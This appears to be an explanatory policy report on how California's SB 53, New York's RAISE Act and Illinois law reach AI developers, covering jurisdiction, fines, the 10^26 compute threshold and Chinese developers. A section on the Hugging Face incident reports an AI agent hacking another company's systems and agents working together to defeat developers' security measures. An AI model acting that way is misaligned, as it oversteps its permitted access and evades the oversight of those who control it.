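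The ruling helps states sue AI companies that have paying customers, because these companies usually know from billing addresses where their customers live. Even before *Briskin*, the Ninth Circuit had held that courts in a state could have jurisdiction over a seller that sold goods through an interactive website and had them delivered there, as Jenner & Block's *Ninth Circuit Considers Personal Jurisdiction Over Online Businesses* describes.

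Courts elsewhere may not follow the decision. A law-firm alert, *Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025), calls it "an outlier opinion." The decision also does not bind California's state courts, where the state's attorney general would most likely file a case under SB 53.

Vermont's suit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is a closer comparison because the state's attorney general brought it in state court. Vermont accused Meta of harming young users and misleading consumers about Instagram's safety. The state's highest court let the case go ahead because Meta had targeted users and advertising markets in Vermont and profited from activity there, according to The American Bazaar. Meta asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether a state could rely on a business model that did not depend on location or had to point to specific activities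 directed at the state, according to SCOTUSblog's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Vermont*.

On May 26, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Vermont's Meta lawsuit proceed*). The Vermont decision stands, but it does not become the rule for other states. The Court also did not decide whether Meta broke Vermont's law.

California's jurisdiction statute lets courts go as far as the Constitution allows, but New York's "long-arm" statute also requires one of the connections it lists. The most useful one for the RAISE Act covers a company that transacts business in New York, or contracts anywhere to supply goods or services there, if the claim arises from that business. The Seoul laboratory's 4,000 subscriptions should satisfy it. A free download is less likely to, since the laboratory may not have contracted to supply anything.

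### Is it enough that residents can use the model?

Lawyers sometimes give a simpler test. Crowell & Moring writes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the California, New York and Illinois laws, as written, each cover "any developer whose models are accessible to users" in that state.

This is mostly right for frontier models under New York's statute, because a model that New Yorkers can use is one that its developer has made available to them. The California and Illinois statutes contain no such test. Any requirement in those states that residents have access to a model would have to come from the presumption against regulating conduct outside the state.

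A model's availability in a state is also not enough to give a court there power over the developer. Suppose a laboratory in Warsaw posts a model's weights on its own website, with no customer accounts, no charge and no advertising abroad. People in Fresno can download the model, but so can people everywhere else. The legal scholar Eric Goldman notes in *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* that *Briskin* kept an older rule requiring "something more" than passive publishing, though he is sarcastic about how clear that standard is. *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?* lists questions Goldman could not answer when he taught the case, including whether aiming everywhere differs from aiming nowhere.

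For the Warsaw laboratory, "something more" might be a paid license or support contract with a company in Los Angeles. Where it posts its weights could also matter. Many laboratories use Hugging Face, a company based in New York. Distributing a model through a New York business gives New York's attorney general an argument that would not exist if the weights were on a university server in Poland. It is far from certain that a court would accept that argument, particularly if Hugging Face stores the files in another state.

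### The Commerce Clause

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer that it also limits state laws that burden this trade. *Sullivan* quotes the usual test, from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. Under that test, a law that treats local and outside businesses alike and serves a legitimate local interest is valid unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

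In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Most of the affected farms were in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating them. The justices refused to strike down the ban merely because it had large effects outside California, but they distinguished it from a law that directly regulated out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the state.

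A developer that sells a frontier model to Californians would have trouble overcoming *Ross*. SB 53 imposes the same duties on developers in San Francisco and Seattle, and writing a transparency report costs much less than rebuilding a farm. But the pork ban applied only to meat sold in California, and SB 53 has no such limit. If the state tried to apply it to a model with no link to California, the developer could argue that this was the kind of direct regulation the justices distinguished in *Ross*. Judges can avoid that problem by reading SB 53 more narrowly. The Supreme Court of California said in *Sullivan* that it would avoid readings that raise serious constitutional questions where the language reasonably permits another.

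Developers might also complain that three states now regulate the same reports. Oracle made a similar argument in *Sullivan*, comparing itself to a trucking company that faced conflicting state rules on trailer length and mud flaps. Duplicate reporting costs developers money, but it doesn't make compliance impossible, because a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's 15-day one.

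Courts have not settled how far the Commerce Clause limits the states. In May 2026, the Supreme Court let stand a ruling that Minnesota's courts could hear a lawsuit between two out-of-state parties over an injury that happened outside Minnesota. The Washington Legal Foundation's *BNSF v. Lynn* (2026) describes this as a missed chance to clear up uncertainty about personal jurisdiction and the Commerce Clause.

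The federal government is also trying to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Crowell & Moring, directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt state laws. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that the commission had yet to act, that federal AI legislation was unlikely in the near term, and that it was unclear whether a commission standard would survive a legal challenge without clearer authority from Congress. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. California's law remains in force, and New York opened its registration portal in November.

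### Collecting a fine

A state can collect a fine only from property that a court can reach. This usually includes a developer's office or bank account in the state, and money that customers there owe it. US state courts generally enforce one another's money judgments, although they have not fully settled whether this includes fines. Courts in other countries traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so a judgment against a company with no American property may have little effect.

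For the four New York cases, the answers would probably be:

| Case | Does the law apply to the model? | Does a New York court have power over the laboratory? | What could the state collect from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign laboratory sells access to New Yorkers | Yes | Probably | Payments that New York customers or payment companies owe it |
| Weights posted abroad, downloaded in Albany | Probably | Doubtful without another link | Possibly nothing in the state |
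| New York bank runs a foreign model in Buffalo | Yes | Only if the laboratory dealt with the bank or has another link | License fees, if the bank owes any |
| Model trained and used only abroad | No | Irrelevant | Nothing, since no fine is due |

New York's filing rules do little to improve these odds. The disclosure statement must name three contacts who can answer the state's questions, but a foreign developer does not have to leave a deposit to cover fines or appoint an agent in New York to accept a lawsuit.

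A court order could hurt a foreign developer more than a fine. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. If the Seoul laboratory earned $30 million a year from New Yorkers, the maximum fine for a first violation would be about 3% of that revenue, while an order to stop selling in New York until it complied would threaten all of it.

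California's attorney general could try something similar under the unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other laws. This might work even against smaller frontier developers, which SB 53's fines do not cover. But in *Sullivan* the court applied the presumption to the unfair competition law "in full force," so the attorney general would still have to show relevant conduct in California.

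### A US parent with an offshore subsidiary

Suppose a San Francisco company with $4 billion in revenue sets up a subsidiary in Ireland. The subsidiary trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on chips in Iceland. It licenses the model to the parent for $30 million a year, and the parent sells access throughout the United States.

The subsidiary trained the model, so it is a frontier developer. It is also a large frontier developer, because the law adds the parent's revenue to the subsidiary's. Moving the training offshore therefore does not let the group avoid either the compute test or the revenue test.

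The parent is a developer if it "initiated the training" of a frontier model and used, or intended to use, enough compute. Owning a developer is not enough. If the parent's engineers designed the model and its managers ordered and paid for the run, the state could argue that the parent initiated the training and used the subsidiary's computers to do it. That argument is much weaker if the subsidiary has its own researchers and made these decisions itself. New York could cover the parent more easily because it could treat the two companies as one "person" acting in concert, whereas SB 53 does not define "person".

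If the parent is not a developer, the duty to publish a transparency report may have a gap. A frontier developer must publish the report when it deploys a model to a third party. Here the subsidiary trained the model but gave it only to its parent, which then sold it to the public. The group could argue that neither company has to publish a report. The state's best answer is that the parent is a third party, so the subsidiary deployed the model when it delivered it to the parent. A court would have good reason to agree, because otherwise any group could avoid the duty by having one of its companies train the model and license it to another.

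The duties to publish a framework and report incidents apply regardless of who deploys the model, so they do not have this gap. The subsidiary has both duties in California, and it also has them in New York because the parent has made the model available to New Yorkers.

The state should have little trouble collecting. California courts have power over the parent because its headquarters is in the state. They probably also have power over the subsidiary, since it licensed the model to a California company for sale to Californians. If only the subsidiary has broken the law, the state would have to prove that the two were not really separate companies before it could take the parent's money, for example by showing that they mixed their funds. But the parent owes the subsidiary $30 million a year in license fees, and the state could ask a court to redirect part of that to pay the fine.

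### A foreign group selling through Singapore

Suppose a group based in Tokyo has $3 billion in revenue. The parent trains a frontier model in Japan. A subsidiary in Singapore signs up customers around the world and has $60 million in sales, including $3 million from California and $2 million from New York. The group has no office, employees or bank account in the United States.

The parent trained the model and is a large frontier developer. Its sales in Japan count toward its revenue, even though they have no connection to either state. The Singapore company is not a developer, because it sells the model but did not train it. SB 253 would cover neither company, because both were formed outside the United States.

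New York's in-state clause is satisfied because people in New York can use the model and section 1425 doesn't specify who must have deployed it. The parent therefore owes New York a safety framework and incident reports. The parent has a better argument against filing a disclosure statement, since that duty depends on the parent's own activity in the state and the Singapore company makes all the sales. New York could respond that the two companies act in concert, or that the parent deploys the model through its subsidiary.

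A court case would be difficult because the company with New York customers is not the one with the duties. A New York court would probably have jurisdiction over the Singapore company, which contracts to supply services in New York. But judges do not automatically attribute a subsidiary's contacts with a state to its parent. In *Briskin*, the plaintiff sued Shopify's Canadian parent and two American subsidiaries, and Judge Collins stressed in a concurrence that each defendant's own conduct had to connect it to California.

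To sue the parent, New York would have to show that the Singapore subsidiary acted as the parent's agent. Evidence that the parent set the prices, ran the servers and decided which countries to serve would help. A subsidiary that bought access at a fixed price and ran its own business would be harder to treat as an agent.

If New York won, it would still have to find property from which to collect the fine. The $2 million from New York customers belongs to the Singapore company, so a judgment against the parent alone would not ordinarily reach it. Apart from its shares in the Singapore company, the parent's property is in Japan, and courts in both countries would probably refuse to enforce a New York fine. New York would have a better chance of collecting if a court treated the two companies as one, because it could then claim the customers' payments, or if the parent later bought an American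 company, because an American court could reach the shares.

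## 2026: which models and companies cross the compute line

California keeps no register of frontier developers. New York will publish a list of the large developers that file with it, but they have until January 1, 2027, to file. For now, a safety framework published under SB 53 is the clearest sign that a company accepts that the law covers it. Anthropic released one in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

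Early estimates put the number of covered companies at five to eight, which is plausible. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all train their own large general-purpose models, so there are seven American candidates, not counting any foreign ones. All seven clearly pass the revenue test. xAI might not have passed on its own, but it belongs to the same group as the social network X, whose revenue also counts. Compute is harder to establish because these companies rarely publish the figure, so all seven are likely candidates, but some may not have trained a frontier model.

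Forecasts of the number of models are much higher. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above that threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It added that such projections are probably too low once a threshold is well below the frontier, because smaller models get less attention and their developers document them less.

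These numbers are consistent with five to eight companies, since a company with 20 frontier models still counts as one frontier developer. But the forecasters expected training runs to keep growing, so a fixed threshold would capture more models over time. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with the growing number of models or gradually raise the threshold, but by late 2026 the main proposal was to lower it.

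### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave the best evidence so far that a very capable model can fall below the compute line. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after their initial training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

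Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave the same figure on X that day. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that some of the models below the line had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. AI companies usually keep these figures secret from competitors. McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would do Anthropic some harm, but thought the matter too important to keep quiet.

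The state laws count compute from reinforcement learning and other later training as well as from the original run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figure includes later training too, which brings it close to the legal count. The two could still differ if Anthropic made a new Claude by training an older one further. The law adds the compute of both stages together, so the disclosure would settle the new model's status only if Anthropic did the same.

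Anthropic also did not name the models. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on the LessWrong post, guesses that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, are above 10^26 and that Opus 5.5 probably is too. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it and Opus 5.0 possibly is as well.

Nesov's earlier estimates show how easily an outsider can put a model on the wrong side. He had worked partly from what it would cost Anthropic to serve its models to customers, and had guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters, with 120 tokens of training text for each parameter. The usual formula then gives:

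6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure he changed his guesses to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

He lowered the estimated number of parameters by less than a third and the tokens per parameter by half. The compute estimate fell by three quarters because the parameter count enters the calculation twice, since a smaller model also needs less text at any given ratio of tokens to parameters. Anthropic would have owed California a transparency report for these models under the first estimate but not under the second. Nobody outside the company could have told which estimate was right, and outsiders still can't tell for any particular model.

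The disclosure covers only released models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts also include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Any of the three would make Anthropic a frontier developer if its training used more than 10^26 operations, even if the model was never released.

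### A covered company with uncovered models

If Nesov is right about Fable and Mythos, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. The main duties would still not cover its smaller models. The safety framework, for example, "applies to the developer's frontier models," according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue has a flagship model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and a cheaper one trained with 8 × 10^25. In California its duties are:

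| Duty | Flagship, 3 × 10^26 | Cheaper model, 8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on release | Yes | No |
| Cover the model in the safety framework | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents involving it | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments from internal use | Yes | No |
| Protect employees who warn of catastrophic danger from it | Yes | Yes |

A model trained with less compute than a company's flagship might be more capable. If the company trained the flagship in 2025 and the other model in late 2026 with better methods, the law could require a detailed report on the older, weaker model and nothing on the newer one. The company can still publish a report on the newer model, and large developers often do, but the state can't fine the company for leaving something out of it.

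New York and Illinois will have the same gap from January 2027. New York's March amendment removed a rule on distilled models that would have closed part of the gap. The rule might have covered Opus 4.8, which Nesov speculates Anthropic partly distilled from a Mythos model.

A company whose models all stay below the compute line has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue and however capable those models are. Even the law's whistleblower protections don't apply to its employees.

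### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

In 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the hack as the first in a series of incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

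McCandlish, citing a recent California review, said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on the compute test of 10^26 operations. He most likely meant *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the state Government Operations Agency report that Newsom released on November 18.

The compute threshold was probably not the only obstacle to reporting. Under SB 53, losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A hack that hurts nobody could fall outside both categories, even if the model took 10^27 operations to train. Lowering the compute threshold alone would not guarantee that developers report the next such hack to the state.

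The final version of SB 1047 also would not have covered any model below SB 53's compute threshold. Only the bill's drafts from before June 2024 might have covered such a model, because they included a performance clause.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports. If SB 53 did not cover the incident, the case presumably rests mainly on other laws.

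The Government Operations Agency's report came out of State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, which referred to AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security measures. Newsom asked four experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. The agency also consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports. This review is separate from the Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions.

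The recommendations go well beyond SB 53, under which large developers write their own safety frameworks. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The state would set baseline standards, and independent evaluators would test models during training, development and deployment.
- Developers would report more kinds of safety incident and maintain verified plans for shutting down their models, which the state could order them to use in an emergency.
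- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

This list contains no new compute figure. It describes the baseline standards as rules that "all AI companies must follow," which, read literally, would remove the compute test for those standards. The standards would then cover the model behind any future incident like the Hugging Face one, but also a three-person company that trains a small model to sort invoices and could hardly pay for independent testing at every stage. Legislators writing a bill based on the report would still need some way to choose which developers the standards cover.

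If developers had to report every case of a model breaking into someone else's systems, whether or not anyone was injured, the state could learn of hacks that don't have to be reported under SB 53, which no compute threshold could achieve. But the wider reporting duty would also have to cover models below 10^26 operations, or the same companies could still leave those models out.

### How quickly the threshold loses its meaning

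*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Using this scale, the paper estimates that the compute needed to match an older model's performance falls about sixfold a year.

At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take:

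10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 after one year

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 after two years

Two years from now, a developer could then build a model as capable as one at today's threshold with less than 3% of the compute. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the later run would cost under $3 million at the same prices, and chips will probably get cheaper too.

The rate is uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it:

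| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |

The last column matters most for proposals to change the law. At the sixfold rate, cutting the threshold to a tenth would offset about 15 months of efficiency gains. After that, a model as capable as one that now takes 10^26 operations to train could fall below the new threshold too. McCandlish expects efficiency to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research, which would shorten that period.

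These figures have limits. Models with equal benchmark scores are not necessarily equally dangerous, and developers don't all get the gains at the same time, because the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. McCandlish himself believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so another company might still need 10^26 operations to train a model that Anthropic could train with far fewer. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0, one of the largest models, took 3 × 10^26 operations and that improvements since then have cut the compute needed by a factor of three, in which case matching it would still take 10^26 operations, which is right at the compute line.

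The case for a falling threshold also depends on what the law is meant to track. If a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, the threshold has to fall as models need less compute to reach that level. If the law is meant to follow the few most advanced models, as SB 53's instructions for the yearly review suggest, the threshold might have to rise as the largest runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. By their median forecast, it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier number than under a fixed threshold. But regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer usually keeps secret, and a model like the more efficient Claudes could still fall below the threshold.

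### The proposal for 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 but called its compute threshold of 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large AI developers, according to 凤凰网. McCandlish acknowledged that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it would cover more of Anthropic's models, and said the company considered this reasonable. He also wanted lawmakers to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

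David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the 10^25 threshold in October, when an AI safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he argued that the leading models used roughly 10^27 operations, about a hundred times the threshold, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

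Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison. The largest models may well take 10^27 operations to train, but some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, which is less than ten times a 10^25 threshold.

Sacks is right that many more developers could reach 10^25. By the hardware figures Erben and colleagues used, a cluster of 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do so in roughly two to six months. At 2024 prices the run would cost about $10 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, about twice their forecast for 10^26. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10^25 to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, so companies that sell in Europe have to track it anyway.

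A revenue test is the obvious answer to the worry about startups, and Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers. Whether it works depends on where legislators put the new number. If California simply replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in the definition of a frontier model, startups above the new line would take on SB 53's lighter duties. It could avoid this by applying the lower figure only to developers with revenue above $500 million:

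| Developer | Present law | 10^25 for everyone | 10^25 only above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $40 million in revenue and a model at 3 × 10^25 | No duties | Lighter duties | No duties |
| Startup with $40 million in revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| AI company with $5 billion in revenue and models at 3 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^25 | Full duties for the larger model | Full duties for both | Full duties for both |
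| Retailer with $5 billion in revenue and one model at 2 × 10^25 | No duties | Full duties | Full duties |

Because of the revenue condition, the lower compute line gives neither startup any new duties today. Sacks's argument is stronger on "eventually", since some startups will grow past $500 million in revenue. But a company that size can afford to write a safety framework, and most people would probably not call it a startup.

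The retailer example is a better objection. The retailer can easily pay for the training run and would still need a safety framework, quarterly summaries for the state and, in Illinois, a yearly audit, even though its model may be far behind the frontier. Bommasani and colleagues warned about this effect of size tests. A threshold of 10^26 excludes most such companies because few have a reason to train a model that large. At 10^25, legislators might have to add a capability test or exempt companies whose models are well behind the best ones.

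Measuring capability directly would deal with both the retailer and the efficient laboratory, but pretraining loss, the measure Kaplan published, is a poor candidate. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do afterward. Outsiders also can't check it without access to the model at that stage. Kaplan himself lists drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. He was discussing when companies should slow down, but the same drawbacks would apply if a state used loss to decide whom to regulate.

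The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by Ziosi and colleagues, gives a useful way to judge the proposals. They describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, by trusting companies to manage those risks while the government verifies their claims. They want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they expect the state's early choice of companies to shape its approach for years. On that view, the main problem with leaving a capable model below the line is that the state learns nothing from it. That is a stronger reason to lower the threshold for reporting duties, which cost little, than for audits and other expensive duties.

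A federal bill could also indirectly change California's threshold, because the California Department of Technology must follow federal definitions in its yearly review where they fit SB 53's purposes. If Congress enacted a threshold of 10^25, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same figure, but California's legislators would still have to vote for it.

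## Chinese developers under the three tests

Chinese developers face the same tests as American ones, because none of the three state laws exempts foreign companies or mentions nationality. Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would matter a great deal to Chinese developers, because their best-documented models appear to fall between the two figures or very close to the lower one.

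Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet companies that also develop AI. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, ByteDance makes the Doubao chatbot, and Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax are younger companies whose main business is AI models. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai makes the GLM models.

### DeepSeek's training compute

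DeepSeek publishes both of the numbers that the usual formula needs. Its largest documented model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, and the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The original run therefore took about:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

That is 3% below 10^25 operations, and less than a tenth of the present threshold of 10^26. DeepSeek would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold with a model of this size.

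Later training probably takes V4-Pro over 10^25, since the equivalent of one trillion more tokens would be enough. But DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of the model for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into a single final model. The laws count later training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model," so DeepSeek could argue that only the original run and the distillation count toward the final model, and not the specialists' reinforcement learning. That argument could matter under a threshold of 10^25, because the original run is only 3% below it. It makes no difference at 10^26, because even if later training doubled the total, V4-Pro would be at only 1.9 × 10^25.

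DeepSeek may also be able to match V4-Pro with much less compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 or 16 billion parameters per token, depending on its configuration. Before later training, it performs about as well as V4-Pro. If its original training run used the same 33 trillion tokens and the higher parameter count, it would take about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, well below even the lower threshold.

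### Moonshot's training compute

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was the largest open-weight release up to that point, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses about 104.2 billion per token. Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens or the chips it used, as 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from Tencent's technology news site, points out. The formula can still show how many tokens K3 would have needed:

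- about 16 trillion to reach 10^25 operations
- about 160 trillion to reach 10^26

DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens to train V4-Pro. If K3's original training run used the same number, it would have taken about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so K3 is very likely above the lower threshold and probably well below the higher one.

Reinforcement learning is the main reason for doubt. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026) reports that Moonshot created about 51.2 million "sandboxes," temporary computing environments where the model practices tasks, during K3's training and evaluation. If the original run took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the sandboxes would have had to add 7.9 × 10^25 to bring the total to 10^26. At 2 operations per parameter to generate each token and 6 to learn from it, each sandbox would have needed an average of almost 1.9 million tokens. That average is hard to believe because K3 can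 hold only about a million tokens at once, although practice outside the sandboxes would add something.

The hardware suggests the same answer. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) supposes that Moonshot has thousands of chips comparable to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Erben and colleagues estimate that 5,000 H100s would need one to three years to perform 10^26 operations.

Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The laws would therefore add the compute from the new training to K3's total, which brings K3.1 Pro closer to the 10^26 threshold but probably not past it.

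### The other five companies

There is much less evidence about the other companies. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in July. If the model uses the same share of its parameters per token as K3 does, and Alibaba trained it on 33 trillion tokens, the original run took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Either assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but only a much larger error would put the model above 10^26 operations.

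Even a rough estimate for ByteDance or Tencent would be a guess. Both could pay for a run of 10^26 operations, and a national chip shortage would not necessarily stop them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. A cluster of 100,000 would use 5% of that total and could complete the run in two months or less. American export controls make such a cluster expensive and difficult, but not impossible, to assemble.

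According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Z.ai and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic, and each spent more on experiments than on final training runs. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, so it would be surprising if either Z.ai or MiniMax had exceeded that figure.

This could change quickly. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to the Chinese business report *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (鞭牛士Bianews, 2026). These companies now have the money for a run of 10^26 operations, but they would also have to get the chips and decide that such a run is the best use of them.

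Chinese developers may not meet the compute test. Epoch AI's essay suggests that training on a stronger model's outputs may let a developer come close to that model's broad abilities with several times less compute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. New York's repealed distillation rule might have covered some of the resulting models.

### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

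ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all pass the revenue test easily. Sacra's *Vertical Integration Enables AI Dominance* puts ByteDance's 2025 revenue at $186 billion. Alibaba's AI services alone had annualized revenue of $2.4 billion by August 2026, and the test also counts the group's other revenue.

The younger companies were still small in 2025, the year that determines their status in 2026. Z.ai had revenue of 724 million yuan, or $104.8 million, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. MiniMax had sales of $53 million in the first nine months of the year, according to *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*

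Their 2026 figures are mostly run rates, which multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve. Z.ai's run rate rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. If sales held at the August rate, Z.ai would earn $667 million from August through December, enough to pass the revenue test for 2027 even without any earlier revenue.

Chinese developers' revenues from open-weight models might not last, because any cloud company can sell those models. Z.ai put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on August 26 and released the weights at the same time. Within 20 days, 26 competitors were selling the model there and Z.ai's share of its use had dropped from 88% to 22%, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an account of Epoch AI research.

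MiniMax will be closer to the threshold. Its run rate grew about fourfold to $800 million. If that growth was steady from January to August and then stopped, its 2026 revenue would be roughly $560 million. Moonshot had a run rate of about $1 billion in September. At that rate, it would need to have earned at least $167 million before then to reach $500 million for the year. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek is also about $1 billion, while the research firm Rhodium Group's is half that, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

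### How the models reach American users

Most of these companies would have trouble arguing that their models have no link to New York. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro directly, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anyone can also download the weights of K3 from Hugging Face.

American companies also build on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2 model from the weights of an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Airbnb uses Qwen, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). At one point that month, the five most-used models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies, including Tencent.

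K3's license requires a company that sells access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if the seller and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. According to 张, Reuters has reported that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3 services. Such contracts would give Moonshot more income and an American court more reason to claim jurisdiction over it.

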